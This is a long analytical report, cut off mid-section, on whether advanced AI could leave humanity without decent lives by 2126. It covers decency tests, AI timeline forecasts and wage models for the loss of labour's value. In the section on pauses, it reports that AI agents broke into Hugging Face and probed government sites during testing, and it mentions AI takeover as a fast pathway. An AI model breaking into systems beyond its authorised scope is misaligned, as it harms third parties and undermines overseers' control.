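# Could advanced AI leave no decent human lives within a century? Seven pathways and how plausible each is

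## What "no decent human lives" would mean

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Public debate mostly concerns extinction, but people could also survive, in their billions or in small numbers, and be hungry, miserable or unable to control what happens to them. Whether advanced AI could leave humanity in that condition a century from now, in about 2126, is a separate question with its own evidence. "Advanced AI" here means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all economically useful mental work.

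Advanced AI might leave no decent human lives in at least seven ways. Human labour could lose its market value, so that most people have nothing to sell. Governments and companies could stop needing people, and so stop looking after them. A small group could use AI to rule everyone else. AI systems could take control and leave some people alive. A pandemic, a war or an infrastructure failure could make civilisation collapse permanently. Machine industry could use up the planet. Or people could end up comfortable but wholly dependent on systems they cannot influence.

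An argument for any of these has to explain different things from an argument for extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress how much the case for extinction has to explain. Human populations live far apart and some depend very little on modern infrastructure, so a disaster that wrecked every global institution would still need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. The case for a world without decent lives doesn't need that mechanism, but it has to explain why the survivors would fail for decades to rebuild, move, or find some tolerable way to live.

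### Three tests of a decent life

A life counts as decent if the person's basic needs are secure, they rate their own life above 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and they have some real say over how they live. All three are required, so neither a well-fed prisoner with no prospect of release nor a free person who is starving has a decent life.

For the material test, *Decent Living Standards* (Rao and Min, 2017) provides a detailed list of goods, intended to cover what people everywhere need, whatever else they want from life. To be included, a good must meet at least one basic need and must not damage anyone's ability to meet theirs. It must also either have no substitute or be what an overwhelming majority of people choose in every country where they can get it and afford it. Refrigerators qualify because nearly everyone who can afford one buys one. Alcohol would not qualify even if everyone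 wanted it, because it harms health.

The resulting list includes enough calories, protein and micronutrients, solid walls and a roof, and 30 square metres of floor space for a household of up to three, plus 10 for each additional person. The home must have 50 litres of water per person per day, an indoor toilet, electric light, and a stove that does not fill the house with smoke. The list also includes nine years of schooling, a phone, a television or internet device, access to transport, and a health system that spends roughly $450 to $700 per person a year, adjusted for local prices.

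Rao and Min describe these goods as necessary but not sufficient for wellbeing, and they concede that the information and communication items are products of current technology. When judging lives in 2126, the needs matter more than the goods that meet them today. A fishing village with clean water, enough food, sound houses and someone who can treat an infection would pass the material test even without televisions.

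The 0-to-10 scale comes from the Gallup World Poll, which interviews about 1,000 people in each country in a typical year. Respondents picture a ladder on which 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 the worst, and say where they stand. This is their "life evaluation". The floor of 4 follows Gallup's *More People Globally Living Better Lives*, which counts people as "suffering" if they place both their present life and their expected life in five years at 4 or below. In the median country, 7% of adults were suffering by this definition in 2024, down from 12% in 2014. At least one forecasting survey has used the same floor. The test here drops the condition about the future, which makes it a little easier for a life to fall short.

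The ladder becomes less reliable over a century because people compare their lives with the best life they can imagine for themselves. People who have never known anything better, such as a population raised in captivity, may answer 6 and pass in conditions that would horrify someone from 2026.

That is one reason to test whether people have a say in their own lives. Rao and Min agree that a full account of decent living must include political, civil and psychological goods, among them the ability to dissent from the institutions that govern one's life. They set most of these aside because self-esteem and political rights depend far less on material things than health does. Gallup asks people whether they are satisfied with their "freedom to choose what you do with your life", and in the median country 81% were satisfied in 2024. But the same captive population might also say it was satisfied,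 so this test has to rest on outward facts. These include whether people can decide where they live and with whom, and whether they can refuse an instruction, leave, or complain to somebody who has to answer. The bar is deliberately low. A peasant under a distant king, who had some say over his life, would meet it, but a slave, who had almost none, would not.

### Everyone, or most people?

Read strictly, "no decent human lives" means that some humans are alive but none of them has a decent life. The phrase can also be read more broadly to mean that most living humans lack a decent life, though some may still have one.

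If one family owned the machines that produce everything, lived in comfort, and kept the rest of humanity in misery, almost anyone would call that a catastrophe. It would meet the broad reading but not the strict one, because the family's own lives would be decent. A single contented village in a remote highland would also be enough to keep the strict reading from being met. To meet it, a cause would have to affect everybody, as extinction does, without killing everybody, and few causes would do that. A process that enriches some people at the expense of others would not, unless the winners later lost as well.

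The broad reading is also odd, because it concerns only the proportion of living people who have decent lives. If a war killed 99% of humanity and the remaining 80 million or so had rebuilt good lives by 2126, the broad reading would not apply, even though the war would be the worst event in history.

A fall also has to last, because what matters is how people live in 2126. A depression that ruins the 2060s but ends by 2090 does not count. The fall does not have to be permanent, though, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will. With a fixed date, a disaster in 2125 would meet the definition even if the world recovered by 2140. Cases of lock-in, where people can no longer change the arrangement they live under, therefore deserve the most weight.

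### How far the world would have to fall

On the ladder, most countries average well above the floor of 4. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, rank 147 countries by their average life evaluation over 2023–2025. The median country, Hungary, averages 5.94, almost two points above the floor. Thirteen countries average below 4, from Ethiopia at 3.99 down to Afghanistan at 1.45, and Afghan women average 1.26. The ranking gives a small country the same weight as India, and national averages hide wide variation, so some Afghans may well rate their lives above 4 and some Finns below it.

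A rough calculation gives a sense of how much damage that would take. Helliwell and colleagues fitted an equation that relates national life evaluations to six factors, which together account for more than three-quarters of the variation between countries and years. Four of the six matter most for the present purpose:

life evaluation ≈ 0.297 × ln(income per head) + 2.82 × support + 0.035 × healthy years + 1.546 × freedom + other terms

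"Support" is the share of people, from 0 to 1, who have someone to count on in trouble. "Freedom" is the share who are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do, and "healthy years" is healthy life expectancy at birth. A 90% fall in income per head would lower the predicted rating by 0.297 × ln 10, or about 0.68 points. That would leave the median country at roughly 5.3, still above the floor of 4. Falling below the floor would require other losses too. Losing ten years of healthy life would lower the rating by 0.35, a fall of 20 percentage points in support would lower it by 0.56, and a fall of 25 percentage points in freedom would lower it by 0.39. Together, the four losses come to 1.98 points, which would put the median country at about 3.95.

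This calculation is based on correlations, and Helliwell and colleagues urge caution because happier people also tend to live longer and cope better with life's demands. No one knows whether an equation fitted to the years 2005 to 2025 would hold in a ruined world. In practice, the losses would also come together, because a country that lost nine-tenths of its income would hardly keep its hospitals. Still, the calculation suggests that poverty alone would cause less misery than one might assume. A pathway that also destroyed health, companionship and freedom would do much more harm than one that only made people poor.

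Countries have fallen this far without AI. Afghanistan's average dropped by almost 2.7 points between the 2013 and 2026 rankings, more than the median country would need to lose to fall below the floor. Seven other countries, including Lebanon, Venezuela and Yemen, have lost more than one point since 2006–2010, and most of the eight are in or near major conflict zones. Over the same period, however, 79 of 136 countries made significant gains, while 41 had significant losses. Togo ranked last in 2013 but has since risen by almost 1.4 points and now averages above 4. Individual countries have fallen below the floor and risen back above it, but there is no recorded case of all countries falling together.

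Poverty is a second measure. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) says that 811 million people, one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day, the line for extreme poverty, a rate that has not changed since 2019. In 1990 the number was about 2.3 billion, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview. For most of humanity to fall below the line, today's number would have to grow about fivefold, to more than 4 billion. No current trend comes close to that. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, calculates that if countries stay on their current paths, the rate will rise to around 15% by 2050, an increase of more than 600 million people, which would be a grim reversal but would still leave about 85% of humanity above the line.

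In Mahler's longer series, around 60% of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in 1950. The estimate is uncertain because surveys from that period are scarce, but if it is roughly right, most of humanity failed the material test within living memory. A world with the poverty rate of 1950 could therefore meet the broad reading on material grounds without being a wasteland. The series is also evidence against permanence, since most of humanity got out of extreme poverty in a few decades.

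A comparison between 2026 and 2126 has to use the same poverty line for both years, because the line can change. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3 a day in June 2025, which added 125 million people to the count without making anyone poorer.

Where the line is set matters even more. About 3.7 billion people, nearly half of humanity, live on less than $8.30 a day, and the World Bank describes most of them as one shock away from falling back into poverty. Hoffmann, Patange and colleagues, in *Subnational survey data reveal persistent gaps in living standards*, used household surveys from 75 low- and middle-income countries and found that many households still lack substantial parts of what Rao and Min's approach requires. If a decent life required every item on the list, or savings against every shock, most people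 might lack one already, and there would be little point in asking the question about AI. The material test therefore has to be less demanding. A person passes if they can count on enough food, clean water, shelter and basic health care from one ordinary year to the next. That takes somewhat more than $3 a day, since Mahler calls that line an "austere" definition of poverty, but many of the 3.7 billion would pass.

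### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints that writers on AI risk often conflate. Human extinction means no *Homo sapiens* are alive. Irreversible civilisational collapse means people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Permanent human disempowerment means humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. The endpoints can overlap, but none follows automatically from another.

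None of them is the same as a world without decent lives. Extinction would leave nobody alive to have a bad life. Collapse would make life dreadful for many people for a time, but the survivors' descendants might farm, raise families and govern themselves in ways that pass all three tests. Sienicki and Sienicki propose no numerical threshold for collapse. A workable threshold is the loss of most of the world's population or industrial capacity.

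Disempowerment is the endpoint that readers most easily mistake for misery. It can happen without a disaster, as people and institutions hand decisions to machines one sensible step at a time, and Sienicki and Sienicki say it can coexist with large, healthy and prosperous populations. The test of a decent life concerns a person's say over their own life, not humanity's influence over the course of civilisation. Most people today have almost no influence over that course, and many of them live well. The danger is indirect, because people would have no means of correcting the arrangement if it began to harm them.

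Some readers will object that a life without any share in collective self-government is not decent, however pleasant it is. Surveys can't settle this disagreement because it is about values. On their view, the estimates should be higher for pathways in which people live comfortably but have no control over how they are governed.

| The world in 2126 | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
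| Every survivor is destitute and under total control | Met | Met |
| One family lives in comfort, everyone else in misery | Not met | Met |
| Most survivors of a collapse are destitute, a few villages live well | Not met | Met |
| People are prosperous and free in private life, but cannot change how AI systems run the world | Not met | Not met |
| Nobody is alive | Not met | Not met |

### Estimating the chances

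Nobody can calculate these probabilities, and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to offer numbers. But a word like "possible" can cover anything from one in a million to one in two, so this report places each pathway in one of four bands. "Remote" means a chance under 1% that the pathway will have left the world in the described state in 2126. "Low" means 1 to 5%, "substantial" 5 to 20%, and "high" over 20%. These are judgements, and another person with the same evidence could reasonably choose the next band up or down. A pathway can also fall in different bands on the two readings, for instance substantial on the broad reading and remote on the strict one.

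The chance of a lasting outcome is smaller than the chance of the disaster that might lead to it:

P(outcome in 2126) = P(disaster) × P(no recovery by 2126, given the disaster)

Sienicki and Sienicki use the same decomposition for their permanent endpoints. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a collapse had a 10% chance and survivors had an 80% chance of recovering in time, the chance of a lasting loss of decent lives would be 2%. The collapse would be rated "substantial" and the lasting loss only "low". Outcomes that develop gradually without a disaster need a separate term, which Sienicki and Sienicki warn against leaving out. The estimates for different pathways can't be added to get a total, because one pathway can lead into another. For example, a small group that rules by means of AI might later lose control of it.

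Each estimate depends on the answers to four questions. The first is what must happen, step by step. Each step needs its own evidence, because showing that AI can do a job does not show that the people who held it will go hungry. The second is what people have already observed in AI systems, economies or history, and what rests on argument alone. The third is whether the process would reach everyone, most people or only the inhabitants of a few countries. The fourth is whether the effects would last. Circumstances in Afghanistan, in Togo and among the poor majority of 1950 all changed greatly within a lifetime, so anyone who predicts lasting misery has to identify what would prevent recovery.

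## When advanced AI could arrive, and how long its effects would take

If advanced AI arrives in 2030, it will have 96 years to change how people live before 2126. It would have 76 years if it arrived in 2050, and 46 if it arrived in 2080. Forecasts published in 2026 differ by more than two decades, partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they are forecasting different things. The effects of advanced AI would also take time to follow its arrival. A system that can do a lawyer's work won't replace any lawyers until people use it, and it may take far longer to affect a farmer in Niger.

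### What the time horizon measures

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

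P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI system can do whatever a person does in two hours. It also does not mean that the system can work alone for that long.

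In the 2025 paper, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to roughly 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate. Growing from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year requires fewer than six doublings. The horizon would reach a working year in about 20 months, by mid-2028, at the faster rate, and by early 2030 at the slower one.

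We can't infer from either date when AI could do a year of somebody's job. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with results that a computer can check, and the people it times start each task with as little context as a new hire. Most jobs involve colleagues, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

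*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements that November. The new suite has much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, on which models did poorly (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capability.

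### AI that speeds up AI research

Trends like these could accelerate if AI takes over the work of improving AI. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. However, OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents, as the Russian site iXBT (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

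Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same kind of data to estimate how long a task can be before agents stop succeeding 80% of the time. He puts the limit at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure, but that gap is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at the fastest rate. The gap matters less than Naam's claim that, at 80% success, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the fast forecasts require.

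Both readings of the data can be right. Agents may complete some long tasks long before they can do so reliably, and employers who want to replace people need reliable agents.

The most disputed evidence concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining its internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's caveats: the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In quick polls, Anthropic's employees said that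 the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR regards these polls as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but money also buys other inputs. As a rough comparison, iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of Epoch's index since August 2025, which is faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for the frontier since late 2024, but far from double.

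AI is probably speeding up AI research meaningfully, but nobody outside the AI companies knows by how much. The companies' own warning thresholds also point to a speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. OpenAI says its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is the first it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

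### What the forecast dates refer to

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company with this AI would rather keep only its AI researchers than have only the best human research team in the world. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Of their milestones, this is the closest to advanced AI as defined here.

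They reach this estimate in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, while extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulations in which AI already speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, the figure they derive from METR's report. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of that speed-up by November 2026.

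A forecast this sensitive to one report deserves some caution. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the median date for a lesser milestone, AI that can replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon, if any, corresponds to that milestone. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a single step. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is also alarmed, but he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

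OpenAI's date, March 2028, is a company target for an automated AI researcher. It says nothing about lawyers or accountants, and companies miss targets.

The slow end of the range comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. They considered AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is more than "nearly all" mental work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If this happens, the median year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it happens at all gives roughly 40%, so their unconditional median is later than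 2050. But the survey predates GPT-6 Astra and METR's report, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Metaculus, a site where anyone can enter forecasts, lies in between. Its milestone of "weakly general AI" requires one system to pass several tests, such as a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Its "first general AI system" must also pass a long adversarial conversation test and have the robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car.

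| Who | What would exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company prefers to all human ones | Likely 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Median of August 2028 |
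| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | Median of October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI above the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

A working range of 2028 to 2050 seems reasonable, with a real chance of later arrival. It leaves between 76 and 98 years.

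### From capability to changed lives

Forecasters disagree even more about what would happen after advanced AI arrives. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute project, those worried about AI risk expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, while the sceptics expected this by about 2450. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly a capable technology changes the way people live.

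In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will come slowly. They distinguish three stages, which are inventing AI methods, building products with them, and spreading those products through an economy. Each stage has its own pace, and the last depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when firms had rearranged whole factories around small motors on each machine and retrained their workers.

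Narayanan and Kapoor expect even longer delays in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, and they argue that these delays are justified. A widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers examined it in hospitals. Even where nothing stops people from using AI, they may use it only a little. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the economic effects will take decades, and that many people will move into jobs supervising AI.

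Unlike electric motors, AI that can do nearly all mental work could help organisations adopt it, by planning the reorganisation, writing software to connect old systems, training staff and preparing the application to the regulator. New companies could run on AI from the start and take customers from older firms that hadn't adapted. Something like this is already happening inside OpenAI, where the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose 62% between September and October 2026, to $2,400. However, a laboratory whose staff build AI can adopt it more easily than almost any other organisation.

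Ordinary firms are adopting AI more slowly. Figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026) indicate that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half of firms would use AI by about 2031 and all of them by around the end of the 2030s. But adoption rarely proceeds at a constant rate, and the figures count a firm that uses a chatbot the same as one that has replaced its accounts department. They also describe AI that still needs a lot of supervision, so they are a poor guide to what firms would do with AI that didn't.

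Physical work adds another delay, because somebody has to build the robots. Suppose that half of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers do mainly physical jobs, and that robot factories reach the output of today's car industry, about 90 million units a year. Building one robot per worker would take 20 years, or about seven if each robot covered three shifts. Robots that build robot factories could shorten this. But the robots have to work well first, and AI's skill at software is weak evidence that they will. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and found exponential trends there too, but METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers also implies a long lag, with median forecasts of 2047 for machines that can do every task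 better and more cheaply than people and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

Laws can lengthen the delay by requiring a human doctor, judge or driver. They can differ between countries, and a government that fears falling behind a rival may relax them.

If the lag resembled electricity's 40 years, AI's effects would be largely in place by 2070 if it arrived in 2030, by 2090 if it arrived in 2050, and by 2120 if it arrived in 2080. All three dates fall before 2126, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is only limited reassurance over a century, even if it is entirely correct about timing. The lag would, however, give people time to notice that things are going wrong and change course.

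### What a pause could change

OpenAI has already paused some of its training. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training that August and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which was lifted on 28 August. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) reported another pause in September, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI had nonetheless released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

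Calls for a wider slowdown have had mixed results. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes the awkward timing of the appeal, which Amodei made while METR was finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. By early December, Amodei had published a second essay on what legislation should contain and OpenAI had suggested a metric for tracking progress (Mowshowitz, *AI #197*), but neither is a binding limit.

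Delays of weeks are negligible over a century, and even a ten-year halt would only move arrival from 2030 to 2040, which would still leave 86 years. A halt could still matter a great deal if developers used it to learn how to control their systems, because some of the worst outcomes could follow soon after arrival. It would have less effect on slow economic change, since firms would keep adopting existing models. If only the most cautious companies stopped, a less cautious one might develop advanced AI first.

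### Pathways that need years, and pathways that need decades

An AI takeover could happen within a few years of advanced AI's arrival, or sooner, because it doesn't require hospitals and farms to have adopted AI first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone there to be using them. Rule by a small group could come nearly as fast if the group already controlled an army or a government, but it would take longer if the group had to wait for robots to replace soldiers and police. An engineered pandemic or an attack on power grids might happen even before advanced AI arrives.

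For these fast pathways, the date advanced AI arrives matters mainly because it affects how much time is left for recovery. Survivors of a collapse in 2035 would have 91 years to rebuild before 2126, while survivors of one in 2115 would have 11. A later arrival could therefore make it more likely that people are still living in the ruins in 2126. But extra decades may not help people living under a regime that can prevent all opposition.

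The other pathways need decades. Office workers could lose their bargaining power within five or ten years of advanced AI arriving, but human labour as a whole keeps some value until machines can also do physical work cheaply in poor countries. Governments would stop needing people only after that, as taxes and armies came to depend on machines. Comfortable dependence probably takes a generation or two, until few people remember how to run things themselves. Machine industry would threaten the habitability of the planet only after growing enormously, which could be quick or slow depending on how fast it can double. If advanced AI arrived in 2080, any of these changes might still be incomplete in 2126.

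## Human labour loses its market value

Most households live on income from their own work, whether as wages or as earnings from a farm or market stall. If machines could do all of that work, nobody would have a commercial reason to pay a person more than the machine costs. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett argues that wages could then fall below what a worker needs to stay alive. He guesses that the chance of this is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

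Barnett is describing AI that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work. This goes beyond the report's definition of advanced AI, so this pathway also needs cheap, capable robots. He is still broadly optimistic about how people will live, because they may have income from investments, governments or charity. Even if he is right about wages, what people would live on instead is still an open question.

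### How a richer economy could pay lower wages

Barnett's argument depends on diminishing returns. If an economy keeps adding workers but can't add some other thing that the workers need, each extra worker produces less than the one before. A simple version of his model has two inputs:

output = A × land^0.3 × workers^0.7

"Land" stands for everything that production needs and that nobody can make more of, and A is productivity. The exponents are illustrative. One AI worker counts as exactly one human worker, so building AI workers has the same effect on wages as a rise in population. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output:

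wage = 0.7 × A × (land ÷ workers)^0.3

Suppose that AI raises the number of workers a hundredfold, while land and productivity stay the same. The wage falls to 100^−0.3, or about 25%, of its old level. Output rises by a factor of 100^0.7, or about 25. Human workers' share of output falls from 70% to 0.7%, because they are now only one in a hundred workers. The owners of the AI workers and of the land receive the rest.

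Higher productivity would push wages back up. A fourfold rise in A would cancel the whole fall, and over a century that takes growth of only about 1.4% a year. But the required rise gets larger as AI workers multiply:

| Rise in number of workers | Wage compared with before | Rise in output | Productivity rise that restores the wage | Share of output that gives every human today's average income |
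|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 50% | 5-fold | 2-fold | 20% |
| 100-fold | 25% | 25-fold | 4-fold | 4% |
| 10,000-fold | 6% | 630-fold | 16-fold | 0.16% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1.6% | 16,000-fold | 63-fold | 0.006% |

A fall in wages to 25% of their original level would be deadly for some workers and only painful for others. Someone who earned $10 a day would get $2.50, which is below the extreme poverty line of $3 a day. Someone who earned $100 a day would get $25, and the number of workers would have to rise about 120,000-fold to bring a $100 wage down to $3.

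There could plausibly be a hundred AI workers for each of today's 3.6 billion human workers well before 2126, and a much larger number isn't out of the question. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, all the world's computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To run a hundred AI workers per human worker, capacity would have to double another 22 to 28 times. That would take about 44 to 57 years at one doubling every two years, and half as long at one doubling a year. Nobody knows how much computation an AI worker would really need, and those doing physical jobs would also need robot bodies.

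The exponent on land is the weakest part of the worked example. In a competitive market, an input's exponent equals its share of income, and natural resources earn only about 5% of world income today, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025). With an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3, a hundredfold rise in workers would cut the wage by about a fifth, and even a millionfold rise would only halve it.

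One reply is that, in the short run, many things besides land are hard to expand. Barnett points out that doubling the US railway network would be a huge project, while the world's computing capacity doubles every few years. An exponent of 0.3 may be about right for a decade or two in which AI workers multiply faster than the factories, ports and power lines they need. But AI workers could help build those things, so the shortage might not last. The other reply is that, in the very long run, resources could become scarce enough to take a much larger share of income than 5%. Trammell and Patel expect that to happen eventually, though perhaps not for a long time.

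Barnett himself is pessimistic about the long run because productivity can't grow forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He is surely right, but this doesn't show that growth will stop within a century. By 2126 productivity might still be growing fast, with AI doing the research, and wages could be higher than they are now even if they are certain to fall later.

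### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

Economists often answer forecasts like Barnett's with the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain by specialising and trading, even if one is better at everything. The principle is correct, but it sets no minimum on what the weaker party earns.

Suppose a robot can pick 100 kilograms of fruit or assemble 10 chairs in an hour, while a person can pick 4 kilograms or assemble a tenth of a chair. For each kilogram it picks, the robot gives up a tenth of a chair. The person gives up only a fortieth, so the person should pick fruit and buy chairs. If a kilogram of fruit trades for a tenth of a chair, the person's hour of picking buys 0.4 chairs, four times what the person could have assembled in that time.

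Now suppose an hour of robot time costs $1. Robots can then supply fruit at one cent a kilogram, and no buyer will pay the person more. The person earns four cents an hour, or 40 cents for a ten-hour day. They have a job and gain from trade, but can't afford to eat.

Comparative advantage implies that this person does better by trading with the robot's owner than by making chairs. But they could still be worse off than before the robot existed, when the same fruit might have sold for a dollar a kilogram. They would be safe if they owned an orchard, since they could eat what they picked, but if they had to rent one, they would be bidding against people who own robots.

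Workers facing advanced AI are often compared to horses. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. They could pull a plough as well as ever, and farmers with tractors could no doubt have found some work for them. But the work was no longer worth the price of the feed, so farmers stopped breeding them.

The comparison with horses shows that being able to do useful work doesn't guarantee a living. Critics often object that horses can do only a few jobs, whereas people can learn new ones. People have moved from fields to factories and from factories to offices, but learning new jobs won't help if machines can do those too. A better objection is that people, unlike horses, own land, factories and AI companies, and in many countries can vote for a pension. Hundreds of millions of retired people already live without selling their labour, many of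 them well. People whose labour is worthless are in the same position as horses only if they have no property, no family able to support them and no claim on a government.

### Will wages have a floor?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study what happens when machines gradually take over work. They break all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Machines can do everything below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement each other, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, so cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable.

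Automation therefore raises wages at first. But eventually too few human-only tasks are left to employ everyone. The remaining workers have to compete with machines, and the wage falls to what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

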